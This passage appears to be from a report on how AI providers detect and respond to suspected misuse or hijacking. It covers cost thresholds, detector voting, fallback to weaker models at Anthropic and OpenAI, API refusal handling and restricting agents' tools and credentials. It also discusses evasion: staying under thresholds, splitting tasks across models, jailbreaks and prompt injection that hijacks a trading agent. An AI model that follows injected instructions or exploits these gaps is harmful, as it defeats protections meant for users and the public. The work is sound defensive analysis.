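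The formula assumes that a restriction has no cost when the suspicion is right. This is false for a stolen key, because the restriction also disrupts the owner's service. If the owner bears the cost c whether or not the suspicion is right, the provider should act when p exceeds c/(eL). In the example, this raises the suspension threshold only from 5% to 5.3%, but the difference is larger when c is nearly as large as the harm the restriction averts.

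A classifier's score often can't be used directly as p. Developers sometimes train a classifier on balanced data, in which half the examples are unauthorised. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 that a session is unauthorised, but only if half of all sessions are. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. Elkan proves the formula for this correction, which assumes that only the base rate has changed and that intruders and legitimate users each behave as they did in the training data.

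Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, made a similar comparison for attacks on computer networks. They gave an attack that wins full control of a machine a damage score of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, depending on the method. Scanning a network for weaknesses had a damage score of 2 and a response cost of 5 or 7. A defender using those scores would respond to the takeover and only log the scan. Their model adds a penalty for disrupting a legitimate user by mistake.

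### Two votes out of three

A designer with three detectors can require at least two of them to flag a session before safe mode starts. Suppose each detector wrongly flags a share f of legitimate sessions and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two will flag the same legitimate session with probability 3f²(1 − f), and all three will with probability f³, so the vote's false-positive rate is 3f² − 2f³. By the same reasoning, if each detector catches a share s of unauthorised sessions, the vote catches 3s² − 2s³ of them.

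With f at 0.5% and s at 95%, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.0075% and the detection rate rises to 99.3%. In the service with a million sessions, this would produce about 75 false flags a day and 99 correct ones, for a precision of 57%. Voting improves detection only if each detector catches more than half of the unauthorised sessions. Three detectors that each catch 40% would catch 35% by vote.

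These gains depend heavily on the detectors making errors independently, which is hard to achieve. A business trip with a new laptop may make a legitimate user look suspicious to location, device and working-hours checks all at once. Suppose that the three detectors give identical results in a fifth of sessions and err independently in the rest. The vote's false-positive rate becomes 0.2f + 0.8(3f² − 2f³), or about 0.11%. False flags rise from 75 a day to about 1,060, and precision falls from 57% to 8.5%.

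Using several language models as judges does not remove the problem, because their errors tend to be correlated. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, including fact-checking and code review. The correlation between errors (0 means independent) was typically near 1 for repeated runs of the same model and averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, if each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges.

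A vote can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If errors are correlated, a vote can even do worse than its average member, though *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that the vote's error rate is never more than twice its members' average. None of this evidence concerns intruders, but a designer who plans to combine detectors by vote should measure how often they are wrong together.

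A simple majority may not be the right rule either. Li and Hai reduced the loss from errors by about 13% when they chose the number of votes according to the relative severity of false alarms and missed detections, and by about 16% when they also accounted for correlation between detectors. Voting makes sense only among detectors that look for the same thing. If two votes were always required, finding a leaked password that still works would not trigger a response until another detector noticed the intruder.

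### Waiting for more evidence

The cost rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which the provider often has. Suppose p is 6%, just above the 5% threshold for suspension, and leave fallback aside. If the $10,000 of harm would build up evenly over 100 hours, and the provider could tell from one more hour of logs who is using the account, waiting that hour has an expected cost of $6. Suspending immediately would cost a probably innocent user an expected $470. Waiting has no such advantage when the harm happens all at once, as when an intruder copies a file.

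When intruders are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes "waiting-time policies".

Choosing the best moment to act as events unfold is called an optimal stopping problem. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies this idea to an organisation's network. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts security alerts and login attempts, updates the probability that an intrusion is under way, and either waits or takes the next action on a fixed list. The defender first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally closes the gateway, which shuts out both intruders and customers. The model rewards the defender for keeping the service running and penalises each interval in which an intruder is inside the network.

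Hammar and Stadler prove that, under their assumptions, an optimal policy has a threshold for each action. The defender should take the next action once the probability of an intrusion reaches that action's threshold, and the thresholds never fall as the defender moves down the list. Closing the gateway therefore requires at least as high a probability as revoking certificates. This supports the graded approach even when the defender can wait. In simulations and on an emulated network, policies trained to use such thresholds stopped nearly all intrusions and did better than acting on every alert.

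The proof relies on assumptions that an AI provider may not be able to meet. It assumes that the intrusion starts at a random time, with a known 1% chance in each interval, and that the defender knows how many alerts to expect with and without an intruder. Hammar and Stadler estimated the expected alerts from 21,000 intervals on their emulated network. A provider with few confirmed intrusions would struggle to do the same.

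When the defender can choose among several actions, the proof also requires that more alerts always be stronger evidence of an intrusion (total positivity of order 2). An intruder who switched off a log could violate this condition, because unusually few alerts could then be a sign of intrusion. Even on the emulated network, the alerts from the two stealthier attacks mostly looked like those from ordinary traffic, and against these attacks the policies were more likely to act before any intrusion had begun.

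Responding during an attack may not be worthwhile even if the detector is perfect. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, shows that the continuing burden of countermeasures can outweigh the harm from the occasional breach, depending on how attacks unfold and how well the responses work. That might be true when a thief runs up a bill that the provider can refund, but it would not be true of the theft of a model's weights, which nobody can undo.

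Later work has extended these methods to new settings but still needs such assumptions. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which covers industrial control systems, lists its simplifying assumptions as a main limitation.

### Objections to the cost rule

The cost rule is less exact than it looks because its most influential number, L, is a guess. L could be as small as the price of some stolen computing time, or catastrophic if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If L were $1 billion, the rule would justify suspension whenever p exceeded about 0.00005%. The base rate in the example is 0.01%, so under the rule the provider should suspend everyone, even without any evidence from a detector. Any L above about $5.3 million leads to the same absurd conclusion.

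L is an average over unauthorised sessions, most of which may do little harm, so if one session in a million led to a billion-dollar disaster, that would add only $1,000 to L. But if the average itself is enormous, or nobody can put an upper limit on the chance of disaster, the provider should withhold the dangerous capability by default and give it only to vetted users, instead of relying on a trigger. Anthropic did something close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to a weaker model, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

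Uncertainty about L also undermines the graded approach less than it undermines any particular threshold. L is the same whichever response the provider chooses, so the response with the lower ratio of c to e always has the lower threshold. In the example, the ratio is about 8 for fallback and 526 for suspension, so fallback comes before suspension whether L is $1,000 or $1 billion. Lee and colleagues cite earlier risk research that supports using such rankings. That research found that attempts to put a number on every cost usually mislead and that relative magnitudes are more reliable.

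When a decision needs a figure for L, the designer can try a range of values. For any L between $1,000 and $100,000, the threshold for fallback is at most 0.8%, so fallback is worthwhile when p is 1.9%. At the same p, suspension is worthwhile only if L exceeds about $28,000. A provider that is unsure of L should therefore be comfortable with fallback but wary of suspension.

The rule also takes s and f as fixed, but attackers adapt. Some will learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. Others may flood the system with false alarms. Lee and colleagues point out that an overloaded response team may have to raise its thresholds and then miss real attacks, so a provider should investigate a surge in flags before making the trigger less sensitive.

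In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) model an attacker who chooses when to start and stop and knows everything the defender knows. Under a similar condition on the alerts, the defender's best response to a given attacker strategy still uses thresholds and takes the least disruptive action first. But when both sides adapt to each other, each may have to randomise so that the other can't exploit a fixed pattern. A provider could do this by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the second check, so that no level of activity is certain to escape notice. The model only partly accounts for adaptation, because its attacker chooses the timing but otherwise follows a script.

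Evading a trigger can also limit the harm an intruder does. If the Mythos Preview group avoided cybersecurity prompts, as reported, it did not use the model's most dangerous skill. An intruder who has to work slowly or stick to harmless tasks is harder to catch, but L is also lower.

Designers who want a more sensitive trigger can also abuse the rule by raising L until the formula justifies it, and the users who suffer the false positives have no say in the figure. A reviewer can check for this by solving the formula for L, which shows that acting at a given p is justified only if L is at least c(1 − p)/(ep). If a team suspends accounts at a p of 0.5%, with the costs in the example, it is assuming that the average unauthorised session does about $105,000 of harm, and the reviewer can ask for evidence of that. The team should also record L and the reasons for choosing it before it learns how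 many users the trigger would restrict.

A separate cap on false positives gives legitimate users some protection that doesn't depend on L. The provider might allow at most one wrongful suspension per 10,000 legitimate sessions, a limit that the two-stage trigger in the example just meets. The cap will let some real intruders through. If the provider can't accept that, it has a reason to restrict the capability openly for everyone instead of suspending individual accounts on weak evidence.

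## Falling back to a weaker model

The main reason to answer with a less capable model instead of refusing is that wrongly flagging a legitimate user then does little harm, only $5 in the earlier cost example. The user can usually carry on working with a slightly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they have to reword the request, find another tool or give up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used fallback models to limit prohibited use, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology, rather than to stop intruders.

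This design relies on the weaker model lacking the dangerous abilities. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 because it considers Opus 5 less capable in biology and so less able to help a malicious user. If that is right, the provider can answer the request without knowing who is asking or why. An attacker who triggers the fallback gains nothing new, because anyone can already choose the weaker model from the menu.

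### When a weaker model is not a safe one

Some evidence from cybersecurity supports the assumption. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, also covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the tasks and passed them to that model. Fallback therefore removes the extra capability when the classifiers fire. But tests of exploit writing are easy to detect because they are openly about hacking, and an attacker who disguises a request may still get Fable 5's own answer.

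The assumption fails when the attacker wants something that any model can provide. Suppose a thief logs in to a company's assistant and asks it to find and summarise every contract on the shared drive. A much older model could do that, so the share of harm that fallback averts (e in the cost rule) would be close to zero. If fallback averted 1% of the $10,000 of harm rather than 60%, it would be worthwhile only when the probability of an intrusion exceeded about 4.8%, rather than 0.08%. If it averted nothing, it would never be worthwhile, and the provider should cut off access to the files instead.

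Fallback may do harm when an agent has been hijacked, because newer models tend to be better at ignoring planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the defence succeeded 99.79% of the time in tests of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23%. If a provider responded to signs of an injection by switching to a model with the lower rate, the defence would fail about one time in 27 instead of one in 480.

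The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview is a less clear case. The users reportedly wanted to try an unreleased model, and a fallback would have denied them access to it, but only if something had triggered the fallback.

Fallback works better against prohibited use, though a patient attacker can split a project between the two models. The stronger model will still help with the parts that look harmless, and the weaker one may help with some of the rest. The provider also has to keep an older model in service and check that it is still weak enough to be safe. If the provider replaces the fallback model with a newer one to save money or improve answers, flagged users will get more capable help.

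### Fallback in the Claude apps

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. As on the newer Opus models, the category of a classifier's flag determines what happens next. For most categories, the app reruns the blocked request on a weaker model in the same conversation, shows a notice about the switch, and labels the answer with that model's name.

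The table also includes the targets for two other models, taken from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. "Dual-use" biology means work that could be used for either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Developing frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
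|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

The fallback model differs by field because a model can be safe enough in one field and not in another. Most users would prefer to fall back to Opus 5, which is better overall than Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that Opus 5 is more capable at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8, though well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds. Cybersecurity requests therefore go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer biology requests because it judges that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk.

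Anthropic describes its blocks as intentionally broad and tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. Its biology classifiers cover so much that the company does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. An occasional weaker answer does little harm, but a toxicologist who gets weaker answers all day has in effect lost the stronger model. The $5 in the cost example would be far too low for that user.

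After a request is flagged, the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, so later harmless questions also go to the weaker model. This is a mild safe mode because it affects only one conversation and the user can switch back at any time. An attacker can also switch back, so the protection depends on the classifiers flagging later harmful requests.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses to send it to a weaker model. This suits work where a late answer is better than a poorer one, such as a delicate change to a large program. Even with switching on, some users get no answer, because the Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request too.

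According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic originally planned one exception to the visible switch, a hidden restriction on some work on frontier models, but dropped it within 48 hours of an outcry.

### Why extracting the reasoning gets no fallback

Anthropic does not explain why it blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning instead of falling back to Opus, but the reason may be that Opus's reasoning is also worth copying. A rival could copy a model by training on its reasoning, and a fallback would give the rival a second source. A fallback would also do little for an honest user who wants to know how Fable reached an answer, because a different model's reasoning explains little about Fable's.

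Developers can trigger this block by accident, because asking a model to write out its thinking before it answers was for years a standard way to get better answers. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, common causes include a scratchpad section for the model to fill in and a "reasoning" field in structured output. The wording that triggers the block may also be in a tool's description, where a developer might not think to look. Retrying usually doesn't help, so Anthropic advises changing the prompt. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, and can read a summary of the reasoning that the API supplies separately.

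### Fallback in Anthropic's API

Programs that call Claude through the API get a refusal by default, because developers have to turn fallback on. The refusal has status code 200, the web's standard code for a successful request, and its "stop_reason" field contains "refusal". Another field usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier is triggered before the model has written anything, the content is empty.

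Most monitoring software counts error codes, so a customer-service program could give users blank replies all day while its dashboard showed no errors. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

A developer can turn on fallback in two ways. With the "default" setting, Anthropic picks the weaker model based on the category of the refusal, and the refusal stands if that category has no recommended fallback. Alternatively, the developer can list up to three permitted models for the API to try in order. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted models as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A developer could therefore choose Opus 5 for cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic's apps send to Opus 4.8, but Opus 5's own classifiers would probably flag many of them.

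Only a flag from a safety classifier triggers the fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns an ordinary error. An answer from a fallback model therefore always means that a classifier flagged something in the conversation.

The record consists of the name of the model that produced the answer, a marker in the content showing where and why one model handed over to another, and a list of attempts showing what each model did. Anyone measuring a model's performance needs this information. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, and that evaluators therefore have to choose between measuring Fable alone and measuring the combination that customers get.

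For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model answered. It stores a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the conversation so far, not the text itself. Later requests in that conversation go straight to the weaker model if they include the fallback setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it avoids paying for attempts that the classifiers would predictably block. These later answers carry no handover marker because no model declined that turn, so a developer who counts only markers will underestimate how often the weaker model answers.

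Sticky routing saves money but adds little security. Anthropic warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time, and a program that omits the fallback setting returns to the stronger model immediately, though the classifiers still check its requests there.

If the fallback model is overloaded or over its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal and suggests a model to retry directly. The mechanism therefore fails closed, which is right for safety but means that a burst of false positives can leave users with no answer instead of a weaker one. Anthropic tells customers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect.

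A classifier may trigger the fallback when the stronger model is halfway through an answer. If the program is streaming (receiving text as the model writes it), the weaker model continues from the partial text. If not, the API discards the partial text and the weaker model starts again. Streaming is smoother for the user, but it lets a possible attacker keep what the stronger model wrote and gives the weaker model a better starting point than it could have written itself. A designer worried about severe misuse might prefer to discard the partial text in both cases, although the user may already have read some of it.

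Agents need extra care because they often start other agents. The fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so one part of a task may fall back to the weaker model while another stops. Retry routines also lack the setting unless the developer includes it, and Anthropic points out that these routines handle the requests most likely to need a fallback.

### How OpenAI's design changed

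OpenAI also began by switching models. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes a fast classifier that picked out anything related to cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model that judged how dangerous it was. OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes restrict low-risk work.

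The restriction could affect a whole account. Users regained GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a verification programme, but verification might not suit everyone, so OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Codex began notifying users of the switch only after the launch. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026), a change to the Codex software dated 16 February, added a warning for each turn in which GPT-5.2 had replaced the requested model.

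In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added a further check before any switch with GPT-5.6. The system card *GPT-5.6* describes this check for Sol and Terra, the more capable models in the family. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either resumes the same model's answer or blocks it.

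Users who did not want to wait could retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this extra check. The switch was optional, and OpenAI said this control would not make Codex change models silently. Like Anthropic's fallback, the option relied on the assumption that a weaker model needs less guarding. Luna still had the two-stage monitoring that OpenAI applied to the whole model family.

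Only part of this design clearly applies to current models. By the end of July, OpenAI's revised help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still described the check and the delay but no longer mentioned a faster model. OpenAI may have withdrawn the option or just shortened the page. The extra check continues on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

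In November 2026, OpenAI was still telling verified security professionals that they might see a message about a request being rerouted to a fallback model. OpenAI says that in the API, suspicious activity on its specialist cybersecurity models instead leads to an error and sometimes a temporary loss of access.

Astra also has a safe state that does not require switching models. OpenAI trained it with an adjustable limit on what it will help with, and applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most dual-use security work, but flagged users keep its full ability for everything else. They would lose that ability if they were moved to a weaker model.

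The drawback is that the stricter setting relies on a very capable model to keep refusing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. A successful jailbreak may barely reduce the model's capability. OpenAI found that, with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under one jailbreak and 83.6% without the jailbreak. OpenAI's other safeguards, after some fixes, cut that attack's success to zero. But if every safeguard failed, a weaker model would still limit what the attacker could get.

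### Weaker answers or slower ones

An innocent user gets a somewhat worse answer after a fallback and a slower one after an extra check. With Anthropic's design, the user also waits for the declined attempt and then for the second model to start. OpenAI gives no typical length for its check. A few seconds hardly matter in a chat, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times. If each of 400 calls took five seconds longer, the task would take another 33 minutes. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop long-running tasks and work that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

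When the extra check clears a request, it preserves continuity better than a fallback, because the same model continues the work. After a fallback, the weaker model receives the text of the conversation but generally can't read the stronger model's stored reasoning, which the API drops. In a long programming task, that reasoning may explain why the stronger model rejected an obvious solution, and without it the weaker model may try that solution again. But if the extra check wrongly blocks a request, the user gets nothing, whereas a fallback will often produce something useful.

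Switching models also adds costs that users may not expect. Providers make long conversations cheaper by caching the processed text, so the model needn't process it again at every turn. Each model has its own cache, so the fallback model must build one from scratch. Anthropic refunds this extra cost through a credit. Its API applies the credit automatically, but developers who write their own retry must claim it within five minutes, and there is no credit for refusals from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 model. The customer also pays for the weaker model's answer and, in some categories, for the blocked request. With an extra check, the cache needs rebuilding only if the user chooses to change models.

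Falling back to a weaker model averts a share e of the harm in flagged requests, the same e as in the cost rule. The extra check blocks a share r of the truly harmful flagged requests. If a block averts all of a request's harm, the check averts a share r of the harm in flagged requests, so it protects outsiders better than fallback when r is greater than e.

With e at 60%, as in the earlier example, an extra check needs to block only three in five harmful requests to do better, which seems achievable. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's two-stage monitoring of GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases. Both stages had to flag a case for it to count as caught, so the second stage must have flagged at least those shares of the cases that reached it. Attackers who study the check would presumably evade it more often than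 these examples did.

The comparison reverses when the gap between the models is very large. If the stronger model could help someone make a biological weapon and the weaker one could not, e might be 99%, and a check that let 5% of harmful requests through would be much more dangerous than a fallback. This is a good reason to use fallback for the most severe risks, as long as the provider has tested the weaker model's abilities in that field. For milder risks, where the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker, fallback gives innocent users worse answers and adds little protection.

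A provider can also combine blocking with falling back to a weaker model. It could run a second check on every flagged request, block the clearly harmful ones, release the clearly innocent ones and send only the doubtful ones to the weaker model. Fewer innocent users would then get weaker answers, and doubtful requests would still not get the stronger model's help. However, every flagged request would be delayed by the second check.

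### One innocent question in both systems

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop makes this request about its login page, and the code turns out to have a flaw that lets outsiders read the customer database. The developer's manager doubts the flaw is serious, so the developer asks for a working exploit to run against a test copy of the shop.

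The table shows what would probably happen to the developer in the Claude app with Fable 5.1 and in Codex with GPT-6 Sol. The steps are uncertain because neither company publishes its exact thresholds.

| Step | Claude app, Fable 5.1 | Codex, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "Find vulnerabilities in my code" | Fable answers, because its safeguards allow this kind of search in source code | The monitor recognises a cybersecurity topic and examines it. Sol answers, because the rules allow people to look for flaws in code |
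| "Write a working exploit" | The cybersecurity classifier flags the request. The app runs it again on Opus 4.8 and shows a notice | The system may pause the answer for an extra check, then resume or block it |
| Result | Opus 4.8 writes the exploit, or its own safeguards block it | Probably no exploit |
| "Now fix the flaw" | Opus 4.8 writes the fix, because the switch lasts for the conversation | Sol writes the fix |
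| Back to normal | The developer selects Fable again and may have to edit the exploit request to avoid another flag | The developer has nothing to switch back, though many such requests could bring more checks on the account |

The answer at the first step depends on the model version. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the original Fable 5 had stricter safeguards and might have fallen back immediately. Codex would probably refuse, based on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same safeguards as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access, compared with 90% for users in its verification programme.

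The developer is therefore more likely to get some kind of exploit from Claude, but gets the fix from a weaker model unless they remember to switch back. That may be the worse outcome, since the fix is what protects the shop's customers. Under OpenAI's original February design, GPT-5.2 might have handled both the exploit and the fix, and the developer might have needed to verify their identity to get the stronger model back.

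If the developer had called Fable 5.1 through the API, the request for an exploit would probably have returned an empty but successful response. With fallback turned on, Opus 4.8 would have tried to answer the request and would probably have kept handling the conversation for about an hour.

Both companies suggest rewording a blocked request. OpenAI recommends asking for a defensive result and leaving out exploit details that the result doesn't require. The developer could ask for an automated test that fails as long as the login page has the flaw. The test might convince the manager just as well, and the developer could rerun it later to confirm that the fix worked.

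## Restricting tools, credentials and machines

When the danger comes from what an agent can reach, the designer has to restrict its actions by limiting the tools it can call, the credentials it uses and the machines it can contact. Switching the agent to a weaker model does little to reduce this danger.

### From read-only access to a full stop

The table lists the main restrictions, roughly from mild to severe. With "proposals only", the agent cannot act, and a person carries out any proposal in another system. With "human approval", the agent acts as soon as somebody agrees.

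| Restriction | What it prevents | What it interrupts | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changing, deleting or sending anything | Every task that ends in a change | Yes, at once, though a missed deadline stays missed |
| Proposals only | Any direct effect outside the system | Work that runs unattended | Yes. People can use or discard the saved proposals |
| Human approval | Actions that the approver recognises as wrong | Fast work, and all work while no approver is available | Yes, but an approved action may be permanent |
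| Spending and rate limits | Large losses and mass copying | Legitimate bursts of work | Yes, at once |
| No network access | Sending data out and receiving an attacker's instructions | Everything that relies on outside services | Yes, though some connections must start again |
| Revoked credentials | Further use of the key or login | Every program that shares it | Usually only by issuing a replacement and installing it everywhere |
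| Frozen state | All further action, while preserving evidence | The whole task | Yes, if the saved state is still valid when work resumes |
| Full stop | All further action by that system | The whole task and anything unsaved | The system can restart, but unsaved work is lost |

The severity of a restriction depends on the agent's job. Read-only access hardly affects an assistant that answers questions about holiday rules, but it disables one that updates customer records. It also does nothing to stop a thief who wants a summary of every contract on the shared drive, since the agent only has to read the files to produce one. Limiting how many files the agent can read per hour would be more effective against that kind of theft.

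A spending or rate limit caps the loss even if detection fails. If an account can spend at most $50 an hour and its owner checks it every ten hours, a thief can spend about $500 before the owner looks. The limit has to apply to the whole account rather than to each agent, because otherwise a thief could start 20 agents and spend 20 times as much.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that human approval takes time and money. When a login is suspicious, the approver should be a colleague of the account's owner.

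*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an interruption called "Narrow", in which an agent continues with fewer permissions. The reduced set has to reach every system that enforces permissions, particularly the service that manages identities. Otherwise, an agent blocked at one gateway might use its old login elsewhere.

Credentials are easier to revoke if each run of an agent has its own, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends after examining security incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The provider can then cut off one suspicious run and leave the others working. If all the agents share an administrator's token, the provider has to stop all of them or none, and it can't tell from its logs which agent did what.

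Stopping an agent can also take several steps. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how well developers have built an agent, counts an emergency stop only if it halts the work in progress. Closing a chat window, for example, may leave a job running in the cloud. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists four ways to stop one: revoke its credentials, block its outbound traffic, freeze its queues and shut down the isolated environment it runs in. Each is incomplete on its own. An agent whose credentials have been revoked, for example, may still have a copied file and a connection to send it over.

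*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these restrictions automatically and in stages. Each tool has one of five risk levels. When the system detects an attack, it lowers the highest level the agent may use, so the agent loses destructive tools first and network tools later. It restores them after a period without further signs of trouble. The tests covered five kinds of attack that manipulate the agent, but not stolen logins. Compared with no protection, the full system cut the attack success rate by about 42% on average and unsafe behaviour by about 38%. The system also filters incoming text and checks each action, so these figures don't show how much the tool restrictions contribute.

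A restricted agent may also treat a blocked tool as a temporary fault and keep trying it. *MI9* (2025), a proposed system for governing agents, therefore replaces write access with read-only access where it can and gives the agent feedback it can interpret. It terminates the agent only as a last resort.

### AWS's quarantine for exposed keys

When AWS finds that a user's key has leaked, it partially restricts that user by attaching a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3. The policy denies roughly 100 listed actions and leaves everything else working. On AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission the user has. The policy's stated purpose is to limit fraudulent charges "while not impacting the existing resources".

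Much of the list blocks what a thief would probably do next. The user can no longer start virtual machines, create other users or keys, or change permissions. Five entries block calls to models on Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, and the steps for gaining access to new ones. The policy also blocks some permanent damage, such as deleting stored files or scheduling the deletion of an encryption key, which would make everything encrypted with it unreadable.

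AWS makes exceptions to keep customers' systems running. For example, the user can't directly let others use an encryption key, but AWS's own services can still do so on the user's behalf, because some of those services need this to open encrypted disks.

A quarantine described as "not impacting the existing resources" can still break the software that runs on them. Servers keep running, but any program on them that uses the quarantined key to read stored files or call a Bedrock model will get errors. An AI product built on that key would stop responding even though all its servers looked healthy. Machines that the thief started before the quarantine also keep running, and the owner keeps paying for them.

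A quarantine that denies a list of actions leaves the user's other permissions in place. A thief can still overwrite stored files or shut down running machines if the user could do so before the quarantine. They may also be able to switch to a role, a separate set of permissions that the quarantine doesn't cover.

AWS has extended the list as thieves have changed their methods. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reports for the security company Sysdig that AWS added about 29 actions in October 2024. These included the five Bedrock entries, which thieves had been using to run expensive models at their victims' expense. Other additions covered services exploited by a cryptocurrency-mining operation that Sysdig had detected in September 2023, so the quarantine left those methods open for about another year. A short list of permitted actions would have closed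 such gaps from the start, but it would also have broken many more legitimate programs, because AWS doesn't know which actions each customer needs.

Removing the policy lifts the quarantine, but AWS tells customers to follow the instructions in a support case instead. The quarantined user can't delete or deactivate its own keys, so the owner has to do that from a different login. Clark notes that the policy protects only keys that AWS already suspects.

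OpenAI and Anthropic take the simpler approach of disabling a leaked key. This makes sense for a key used mainly to call models, since it has few other uses to preserve. Disabling a cloud key could also interrupt systems such as a company's payroll.

### A trading agent reduced to small proposals

AWS applies the same list to every customer, but Shajari's design lets each owner decide which powers an agent keeps when the evidence for trusting it lapses. In one example, an agent that manages a portfolio of shares reads a web page containing instructions that conflict with its owner's, and a monitor finds that the page is influencing the agent's decisions. The system records that it can no longer rely on the agent's context, meaning the text the agent is working from, and the owner's policy removes the agent's power to trade. Nobody has to establish whether the agent is confused or hijacked.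 The agent can still analyse shares, make recommendations and propose orders of up to $1,000, but a person has to approve each order and a separate process carries it out.

This keeps much of the agent's useful work going, but it depends heavily on the approver. The text that corrupted an order may also have corrupted the agent's explanation of it, so the approver needs to see the original market data. The owner should also cap the total value of approved orders, because ten orders of $1,000 add up to $10,000.

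Shajari proposes this response to a corrupted context but did not test it. The closest experiment was a simulation that changed the market instead of the agent. The agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 in the market conditions for which it had been evaluated. When the market moved outside those conditions, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose orders for a practice account. It regained its authority when the market returned to those conditions. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live after the same change, with a $5,000 limit. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

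The experiments therefore show that the switch works once a program reports a relevant change. Detecting that a web page has taken over an agent is much harder, and Shajari leaves that to other detectors.

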